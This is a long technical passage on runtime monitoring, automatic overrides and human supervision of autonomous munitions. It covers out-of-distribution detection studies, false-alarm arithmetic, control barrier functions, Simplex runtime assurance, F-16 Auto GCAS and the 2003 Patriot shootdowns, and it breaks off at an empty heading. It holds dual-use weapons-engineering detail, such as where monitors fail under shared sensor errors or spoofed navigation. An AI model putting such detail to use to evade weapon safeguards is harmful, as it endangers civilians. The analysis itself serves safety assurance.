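The monitor in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* runs in the ground station and reports to the remote pilot. That is sensible for a civilian drone, but a munition that lost its link to the station would keep flying unmonitored.

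*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists several causes of geofence failure: inaccurate boundary definitions, failed satellite navigation sensors, bad weather and malfunctioning actuators, the parts that move the control surfaces. A monitor can detect some of these. If an actuator jams, for example, the measured position drifts towards the boundary and triggers an alert. But the monitor can't detect a boundary that was entered wrongly, because it checks the munition's position against that same boundary, so the munition can fly outside the authorised area without triggering an alert.

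Navigation integrity checks address the sensor failures. A satellite receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time, so a fifth lets it check the answer. If no single position fits all five signals within their normal errors, at least one signal is bad. The monitor can also compare the satellite position with inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and rotations and needs no outside signal. If the inertial unit shows 500 metres of travel over ten seconds and the satellite position has jumped 900 metres, at least one of them is wrong. A slowly growing error, whether from a fault or an enemy's false signals, is harder to catch because inertial navigation also drifts, so the monitor has to tolerate some difference.

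Comparing images can also help detect misidentified targets. A thermal camera may show that a "tank" in the ordinary image is as cold as the field around it, which suggests a decoy or a wreck. A monitor can also compare successive images and raise an alarm if the same object is classified as a lorry in one frame and a tank in the next. If only two sensors are compared, though, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. These checks also miss a civilian lorry that looks like a military truck to every sensor in every frame.

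### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether an image resembles those the software was trained on. The idea is that trained software is least reliable on unfamiliar images, so a monitor that detects them should give warning of mistakes.

Unfamiliarity is different from a breach of limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions its designers intended, while a rare European sign is within them but may barely appear in the training images. The software may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the images. An ambulance could be familiar to a munition's software and still be forbidden as a target.

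*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea directly on radar images of military vehicles. The researchers, largely from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types, adding heavy random noise to help the networks cope with real images. Each network turns an image into a list of 256 numbers before it chooses a class. The monitor measured the distance from that list to the nearest reference example. It flagged the image if this distance was greater than 99% of the distances between reference examples and their own nearest neighbours. If the method worked as intended, it would flag about 1% of familiar images and a much larger share of those the network was likely to get wrong.

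Rainey and colleagues reported detailed results for four versions of the network:

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the added noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The monitor flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones taken from similar angles, although the network performed better on the simulated images. On the steeper images, a small set of 114, the version with the most flags was also the most accurate. The monitor did flag all 7,200 photographs of household objects, but inputs so unrelated to the task are easy to detect.

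The monitor's flags were somewhat useful on the similar-angle real images. The networks got 76–92% of the unflagged images right, compared with 52–78% of the flagged ones, but that still left errors in 8–24% of the images that passed the monitor. Rainey and colleagues concluded that their detection method is not a good proxy for whether the network can perform its task.

Combining several kinds of monitor helps but has drawbacks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three together on software that finds the runway in pictures taken by a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The second checked the picture for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges, without using the runway software. The third checked the neural network's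 internal values for patterns unlike those seen when it detected the runway correctly.

The runway software made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The monitors each caught different mistakes, and together they correctly rejected 9.7% of all images, or nearly half the errors. They also rejected another 31.1% of all images, which the software had handled properly. The error rate among accepted images works out at 17.7%, only slightly lower than the original 20.2%. Dario and colleagues judged that the monitors wrongly rejected too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

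When mild random noise was added to the pictures, the check on picture properties rejected almost everything, including the 68% of images the runway software still got right. With a medium "frosted" blur, it caught errors in 6% of images and missed them in 33%. With the same settings, a monitor can therefore be too strict about one disturbance and too lax about another, and nobody can choose which disturbance a battlefield will produce.

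Newer detectors still have this problem. *TriScore* (2026) reports a test in which software learned some categories of image and detectors then had to separate these from categories it had never seen. A munition is in roughly the same position when it encounters a vehicle missing from its library. Three recent detectors, when tuned to sort 95% of one group correctly, got about half of the other group wrong, averaged over four sets of images. Handwritten digits were fairly easy to sort, but small photographs were much harder.

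Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable way to notice a broken camera or a scene completely unlike those the software was trained on. But the evidence does not support relying on it to flag a farm lorry, which looks much like the targets the software learned to attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a far better monitor than these would mostly raise false alarms if real breaches are rare. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a monitor catches 99% of those flights but also flags 1% of sound ones. Over 100,000 flights:

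- 100 go wrong, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 are sound, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The other 999 are false alarms from the 1% of sound flights that the monitor flags by mistake, and they outnumber the real alarms because sound flights are far more common than bad ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one sound flight in 1,000.

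The 1% in this example is a false-alarm rate per flight, which is much stricter than 1% per check. A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,800 checks in half an hour. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every flight would have at least one. Keeping the rate at 1% per flight would allow about one false alarm in 180,000 checks. Successive checks are not independent, since one odd shadow can affect many frames in a row, but a per-image error rate must still be converted to a per-flight rate before it is much use for judging a whole mission.

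The same arithmetic applies to other detectors of rare events. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) concerns microphones that listen for drones over long periods when few are present. The study sets the detector's thresholds to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, 1% or 5%, on background recordings, then counts how many drones it finds. It also applies the same thresholds to two unrelated sound collections to check whether the false-alarm rate holds there. A weapon's monitor needs a similar check at least as much, given how badly Shaya's networks did in new scenes.

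Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If every alarm ends the flight, the force loses about ten sound flights for each bad one it prevents. That might be acceptable for a cheap munition searching for targets near a town, but stopping a ship's gun during a missile attack could lead to the loss of the ship. If the alarm goes to an operator, part of the harm is reduced attention, since someone who has dismissed ten false alarms is likely to respond more slowly to the eleventh alarm.

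Adding a second monitor could raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 91%. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree leaves 98 real alarms and about 10 false ones. Requiring agreement also means missing one more breach per 100,000 flights. If both monitors make the same mistakes on the same flights, the share stays at 9%.

### Monitors that share the weapon's errors

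Independence is hard to achieve because the simplest monitor relies on the weapon's existing equipment. If the munition's only navigation source is off by 400 metres, the autopilot steers by the wrong position and the geofence checks that same position. Both register the munition as inside the square, even if it is actually outside. In the notation used earlier, the monitor tests whether *m* belongs to *D*, so it cannot detect an error in *m*.

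A monitor that runs on its own computer can keep working if the autopilot software crashes, but a bad reading from a shared sensor would still cause errors in both. Ancel et al. (2024) flew small uncrewed aircraft with a safety system that operated independently of the autopilot, whose software was not certified as reliable. The aircraft met several hazards in each automated flight, some at the same time, and the system dealt with each before the flight continued.

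NASA's Safeguard is a prototype geofencing system for small and midsize drones. Hayhurst describes it as an independent unit that does not rely solely on GPS and that detects boundaries with formally verified algorithms, meaning ones mathematically proven correct. The proof covers the geometry but not the accuracy of the position data, which is why the extra navigation source matters. A separate sensor and computer add weight and cost to a munition that is destroyed on first use.

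Shared training images can make a second network's check on targets unreliable in the same way. Shaya compared a network first trained on photographs with SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the other network, so it relied even more on the background despite its radar training. Both did badly in the new scenes. Two networks with different designs and histories can still learn the same misleading cue from the same images, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they had identified a target correctly.

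### What the operator needs to see

The directive calls for transparent feedback in general terms and requires a monitoring regime before a weapon is fielded. The regime must identify changes in surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. The directive does not set a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, or specify what an alarm should display.

An operator who knows only that an alarm has sounded, and that 9% of alarms are real, has little basis for a decision. This suggests that the display has to at least identify the limit at risk, show the measured value with its likely error, and give the time left before the breach or the impact. A person can judge a message such as "Position 40 metres inside boundary, error up to 30 metres, crossing in one second".

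To check the target's class, the operator also needs the image itself. A label such as "military truck, 94%" gives only the software's conclusion, so an operator who sees nothing else will repeat any error in it, as a second monitor would. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes how American developers are building runtime monitors and operator displays into software for uncrewed combat aircraft. One of these products, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, shows the operator fused sensor data and recommendations. Fusion makes a crowded picture easier to read, but it can hide a conflict between the thermal camera and radar readings unless the display shows that conflict separately. The Lieber Institute warns that operators may rely too heavily on such recommendations.

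The operator also has to be able to tell whether a monitor has detected no breach or has stopped working. If the geofence check has crashed or the satellite receiver has stopped updating, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the munition is within its limits. A display that shows when each check last ran and how old the image is lets the operator notice the failure before the munition commits to a dive.

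## Stopping in time: the control theory

The example munition flies at 50 metres a second. If it starts to turn only after crossing the edge of its authorised area, it will fly hundreds of metres further out before it comes round. It therefore has to start early enough to finish the turn inside the boundary. Control engineers can calculate how early, and they can build a system that turns the aircraft at that point without waiting for a person. Many F-16 fighters already carry a similar system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

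### Room to turn

Suppose the munition is flying straight at one side of its five-kilometre square. A fixed-wing aircraft turns by banking, and the radius of its turn is its speed squared, divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, whose tangent is 1, the radius is 2,500 divided by 9.81, or about 255 metres. After a quarter-circle, the munition is flying parallel to that side and is about 255 metres closer to it than when the turn began.

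The munition also travels some distance before it starts turning. Detecting the problem and carrying out the command take one second each, and if an operator has to make the decision, that takes another six.

| | Automatic turn | Turn ordered by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the turn starts | 2 s | 8 s |
| Distance flown during the delay | 100 m | 400 m |
| Turn radius | 255 m | 255 m |
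| Position error | 30 m | 30 m |
| Distance from the fence at which the process must start | 385 m | 685 m |
| Share of the square further from the fence than that | 72% | 53% |

In the six seconds the operator takes to decide, the munition flies 300 metres, which is more than it needs for the turn itself. With an operator deciding, almost half of the authorised area is so close to an edge that a munition flying straight at that edge could not turn in time.

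A geofence alarm set to five seconds before the boundary, as in the earlier example, would sound 280 metres from it, too late even for an automatic turn. This munition needs 7.7 seconds of warning to turn automatically and 13.7 seconds if it has to wait for an operator.

The distances shrink when the munition approaches at an angle. At 30 degrees to the fence, it gets 50 metres closer during the two-second delay and another 34 metres closer while turning parallel. With the position error added, an automatic turn can start 114 metres from the fence. A monitor that accounts for heading can therefore let the munition operate much closer to the fence than a fixed 385-metre strip would.

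### States from which a breach is unavoidable

A system can be within its limits and still be certain to exceed them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall.

The backward reachable set contains all such states, along with the breaches themselves. Once a system is in the set, no command can prevent a breach. The set is called "backward" because engineers compute it backward in time. They start with the states that are already breaches, which for the munition are all positions outside the fence. Then they step back a fraction of a second and add any state from which every available command leads into the set. They repeat this until the set stops growing.

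Wind and other disturbances make the test stricter, because a state now belongs to the set if some disturbance within the assumed range can make every command fail. *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control* (2022) defines the set for two vehicles, one of which steers towards a collision. While the other vehicle is outside the set, it has a sequence of commands that avoids the crash, whatever the first vehicle does.

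In still air, the munition cannot avoid breaching the fence if it is closer than 255 × (1 − cos *θ*) metres, where *θ* is the angle between its path and the fence. This distance is zero when the munition flies parallel to the fence and 255 metres when it flies straight at it. Delay and position error add to this distance.

Most problems need a computer, which typically stores the set as a grid. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for two variables, such as distance and heading, has 10,000 cells, and a grid for six has a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the most general of these methods, describes computational complexity as the tradeoff for the method's flexibility. However, engineers can do the heavy calculation in advance. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) stores the result in a table that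 the vehicle can consult almost instantly.

This calculation assumes that the aircraft will make the best possible manoeuvre. A real system has only the manoeuvres its designers gave it, and a poor choice makes more states unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that can escape only by turning in one direction. If it is flying straight at the boundary, it needs one turn radius of room. If it is flying parallel to the boundary and can turn only towards it, it needs two, which would be 510 metres for the munition. In that position, a munition that could also turn away from the boundary would need no room.

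### The barrier condition

The backward reachable set marks the last moment for action, whereas a control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach that moment. The function, *h*, turns the state of the system into a single number, the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The controller must always choose commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

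Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and it is negative when the system is getting closer to the edge. The designer chooses *α* (alpha), a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. The main result in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is that if a system has such a function, a controller can keep the system inside the safe set.

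The hard part is finding *h*. For the munition, *h* can be the distance from the fence minus the room needed to turn, 255 × (1 − cos *θ*). This margin stays constant in a full 45-degree bank away from the fence, so the munition always has a command that satisfies the condition. Distance alone does not work, because banking changes the heading, and the closing speed falls only as the heading changes. A munition that got too close while flying straight at the fence would have no command that satisfies the condition.

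Suppose the designer sets *α*(*h*) to half of *h* per second, and the munition flies straight at the fence at 50 metres a second. With 100 metres of margin, the condition allows the margin to shrink by 50 metres a second, so the munition can still fly straight, but with any less margin it must start to turn. On the same heading, it must turn at half its maximum rate with 50 metres of margin, and at its maximum rate with none. If *α*(*h*) is instead five times *h*, the munition can fly straight until the margin is only 10 metres, but must then turn sharply. The first setting makes the munition turn earlier and more gently, while the second leaves more of the area usable.

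The allowance for delay and position error must also be subtracted from the margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the general problem of keeping a barrier function valid when the controller's measurement of the state is uncertain.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

Runtime assurance uses these calculations. A monitor checks a complex controller that nobody has been able to verify, and hands control to a simple, verified backup before the system breaks a limit. The design grew out of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since adapted Simplex for flight control and spacecraft.

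A Simplex design is appealing because it leaves engineers with much less to prove. They verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and leave the neural network unverified. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no flight test programme could show that a neural network meets that standard.

For the munition, one version would go through the following cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

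1. The search software, which is the untrusted controller, proposes a command, such as flying straight on towards a vehicle near the fence.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would put the munition a tenth of a second later.
3. From there, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, a 45-degree turn away from the fence followed by steady circling. It allows for delay and position error.
4. If the simulated path stays inside the fence and ends in a circle that the munition can hold, the switch passes the proposed command to the controls.
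5. If the simulated path crosses the fence, the switch rejects the command and the backup flies the munition.

The monitor accepts a command only if the backup would still work afterwards. By induction, if the backup works at launch, it works for the rest of the flight, whatever commands the search software proposes.

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, active set invariance filtering, which uses the barrier condition directly. The filter changes the proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy the condition, so the munition would turn away from the fence gradually.

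The designer also has to decide when the search software gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the munition is clear of the fence, the software may steer it straight back toward the same vehicle, and the two controllers may alternate until the fuel runs out. A "latched" switch keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition, such as a person reviewing what happened. The latched version fits better with the American directive's requirement to end the engagement or obtain an operator's input.

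### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM turned this design into engineering requirements for uncrewed aircraft, first issued in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269-21. It is meant for aircraft that need approval from civil aviation authorities, but its terms carry over to a weapon quite easily.

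The standard distinguishes the "predefined bounds" from the "trigger threshold". The bounds are the real limit, and crossing them means that the assurance system has failed. The threshold lies inside the bounds, and crossing it activates the backup. For a munition flying straight at the fence, the fence is the bound and the 385-metre line is the threshold. The backup flies the munition between them.

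Designers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also ensure that exactly one controller is in charge at any time and that the system detects failures in its own parts. The standard recommends that they specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, but does not set one. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

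The ASTM standard allows a human to be either the complex controller or the backup. An operator with an abort button would be a backup, and the six seconds of thinking would count towards the delay designers have to measure. The standard also requires a backup's output to be available the moment the monitor selects it, and a person watching three other munitions may well not meet that requirement.

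For weapons, the most useful idea in the standard is coverage. The system limits the aircraft's behaviour only in situations where some monitor can detect the problem and some backup can fix it. When the munition dives on a farm lorry, the backup could pull it up for most of the dive, but no monitor detects the mistake. In the last second, it is too late to pull up, even if a perfect monitor detects the mistake. Both situations are outside coverage, and the standard does not permit using the system there.

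### Learned controllers

Recent work applies the Simplex design to controllers that learned their behaviour from data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a reachability calculation, run during operation, to determine when to take control away from the learned software. It stresses that the backup does not have to do the same job as the learned software. A munition's backup only has to turn and circle, without recognising a truck or planning a search.

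*GURU* uses the design at several levels of a larger system. Learned agents make proposals, validated algorithms provide the trusted alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. Aviation still has no finished process standard for certifying learned components, though *GURU* lists one as under joint development by the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. If a weapon's maker keeps retraining the recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage, the proof about the fence still holds after each update, provided that the monitor does not use that software's output.

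A monitor for target class would have to use the perception network's output or find another source. A second network could share the first one's faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design from steering to perception by using different algorithms or sensors to check what the learned software perceives. This seems promising for tasks such as detecting obstacles, because a simple, verified algorithm can establish from laser ranges that something solid is ahead, but nobody has a comparably simple way to verify that it is a military truck.

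### Stopping a dive

The dive is harder to stop than a flight towards the fence. The dive lasts ten seconds, and an operator's stop takes eight of them, which leaves the munition two seconds to pull out.

Suppose the munition keeps flying at 50 metres a second and can accelerate across its path at twice the acceleration of gravity, after allowing for gravity itself. It then pulls up along a circle of radius 127 metres. In a 45-degree dive it has to start about 1.1 seconds before impact, which leaves the operator about 0.9 spare seconds instead of two. In a dive steeper than about 76 degrees, it would have to start more than two seconds before impact, so it hits the ground anyway, though it may still have time to make its warhead safe.

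An automatic stop needs only two seconds to take effect, so the 45-degree dive remains recoverable until about 3.1 seconds before impact. The other six seconds are an assumed response time for the operator. If the decision takes nine seconds, the command takes effect one second after impact. Experiments with operators are needed to measure how fast people actually respond.

All of this also assumes that the evidence of a mistake is visible when the dive begins. If the lorry becomes recognisable only halfway down, when it fills more of the image, the operator needs eight seconds but has only five. An automatic rule could still act in time, if one existed that could recognise the lorry.

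### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known runtime assurance system in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It compares the F-16's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

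Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had given the right order in time, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. For the same reason, an abort command for a munition should go to the monitor or the switch, not through the search software that may be causing the problem.

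The designers ranked their rules in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions.

- Under "do no harm", the pilot can interrupt a pull-up. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and when equipment it depends on has failed.
- Under "do not interfere", it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.
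- Under "prevent collisions", it acts when the predicted recovery path, with a margin, meets the terrain, and it gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The collision-avoidance system's limit on nuisance activations came from a 1995 study. Pilots flew toward the ground in various ways, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From these results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. An activation within that time does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so a system that pulled up earlier might have saved fewer people.

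Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a company page that appears from its contents to date from about 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system. A pilot who was merely distracted might have recovered without it, but that is hard to argue for one who was unconscious when it rescued him. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

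Other forces are still adopting Auto GCAS. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwan's fleet, and new flight software reached testing in July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system of this kind, as Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026. The US Navy will soon start installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

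Auto GCAS shows that a military aircraft can carry an automatic override that its users accept, but some of its rules would be wrong for a munition. When its sensors fail, it does nothing, which is sensible because a pilot is usually flying the aircraft. A munition with a failed monitor and no other supervision would keep searching for targets, so it should probably stop by default. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot cancel a pull-up. On a munition, the same power would let an operator, or a faulty command, send the weapon past its own boundary.

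### What the proofs assume

A proof that the munition will stay inside its fence applies to a mathematical model of the munition. Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. For example, if a damaged wing limits the munition to 30 degrees of bank, its turn radius grows from 255 metres to about 440, and a turn that starts 385 metres from the fence ends beyond it.

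Disturbances and measurement errors must also stay within the ranges that the designer assumed. The 385-metre figure assumes still air. A wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the fence carries the munition about 105 metres further during the delay and the turn, so the turn would have to start about 490 metres out. The designer can allow for such a wind, although this reduces the usable area, but the proof does not hold if a gust is stronger than assumed.

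The proof also needs a safe state, a condition that the system can reach and then hold indefinitely. A car can park, and for a fixed-wing aircraft Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in a circle clear of obstacles, though this is safe only while the aircraft has fuel. One of their spacecraft examples treats fuel as part of the system's state, and a munition's designer would have to do the same.

### A safe state for a weapon

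When an F-16 is flying away from the ground with its pilot awake, the emergency is over. The munition has no equally good fallback. Circling keeps it within the fence, but it is still a live weapon and will eventually run out of fuel. Flying home takes an explosive over friendly troops. Crashing into empty ground requires an accurate map of which ground is empty, and may leave an unexploded warhead behind. Detonating at height scatters fragments over whatever is below. The least harmful choice depends on where the munition is, so the backup may need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them.

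A gun on a ship under missile attack may have no safe state, because neither firing nor holding fire is safe in the sense the proof requires.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that deal with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit both the ground and a geofence may avoid the ground by crossing the fence. A munition pulling out of a dive near the edge of its square could leave the square in the same way. A system that considers the limits together can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

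The hardest problem is that some of a weapon's limits cannot be measured as a distance. A munition approaches a fence gradually, so its margin shrinks from 500 metres to 400 and the monitor can act before the margin reaches zero. But a target's status can change suddenly, as when the software classifies a vehicle as a military truck in one frame and a school bus in the next, or when a crew surrenders. No barrier function can give advance warning of such changes.

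A designer could partly get round this by making the munition treat every target as forbidden until it receives confirmation. If none arrives, the munition would pull up automatically just before recovery becomes impossible. A slow or unsure operator would then cause a missed attack rather than a wrongful one. But a munition that needs a person's consent for each target is semi-autonomous, and it cannot attack once it loses its link.

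## Whether a human supervisor can intervene in time

The timing for the example munition assumes that its operator can decide to stop an attack within six seconds, but real operators may be slower. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI helps to choose targets, partly because AI shortens the time available to intervene.

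The argument that supervision is often nominal rests on the three things a supervisor must do to stop a wrongful attack: notice the error, doubt the machine enough to overrule it, and act before the harm is done. If the supervisor fails at any step, the attack goes ahead. Supervision can therefore fail often even when the supervisor is only somewhat unreliable at each step. For example, a supervisor who managed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, would stop only about half of wrongful attacks.

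### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. A battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the crew can still abort a missile in flight, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

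During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

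The inquiry found many causes, most of which were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen:

- The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, written to cover every such missile in the world. The Tornado's descent fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
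- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous" in the sense that the battery was cut off from headquarters. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

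The crew had a minute, ten times as long as the operator in the example, so lack of time does not seem to be the main explanation. They had almost no basis for doubting the machine's label. Their only other evidence was a missing IFF reply, which had helped produce that label. The inquiry thought that a better view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

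Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to recheck the target. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the expected position of the missile, its own seeker switched on and detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

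An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and he doubts they knew they were shooting at an aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the investigation's public summary gave no details.

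The F/A-18 case is the better evidence for the argument that human supervision can be nominal. A person had a working abort and did not use it. The safeguard that commanders had added ten days earlier also meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, which means about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 friendly flights. Because friendly flights so far outnumbered enemy missiles, even this tiny error rate made a large share of the engagements wrong, as with a monitor that looks for rare breaches.

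The Army knew of the identification problem beforehand. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in an internal 2003 briefing that exercises had shown too few aircraft being positively identified, and recommended running the system manually. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Hawley likewise traces the operators' failures to decisions designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He concludes in *Patriot Wars* that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

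### Noticing the error

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied lapses in attention during long monitoring tasks since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. The task was far duller than running a Patriot battery, but easier in one respect, because a double jump came every few minutes, while a weapon's supervisor may wait months for a real error.

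Reliable automation seems to make failures harder to notice. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The participants were not professional pilots and the sessions were short, so the exact figures do not transfer to a weapon. The direction of the effect is still a problem for designers, because a supervisor has little reason to check a weapon that nearly always behaves the same way.

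Automation also leaves operators less aware of the situation. Hawley describes how people who no longer do a task themselves detect abnormal situations later and take longer to regain control. Over the years they may also lose the skill. A Patriot supervisor who has not followed the air picture for an hour has to rebuild it before he or she can interpret an alarm, and doing so uses up part of the minute available.

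Supervisors can fail to intervene in time even when they aren't bored. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew were busy with a Houthi attack at the time. Their IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, but the people on duty did not know it wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

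### Doubting the machine

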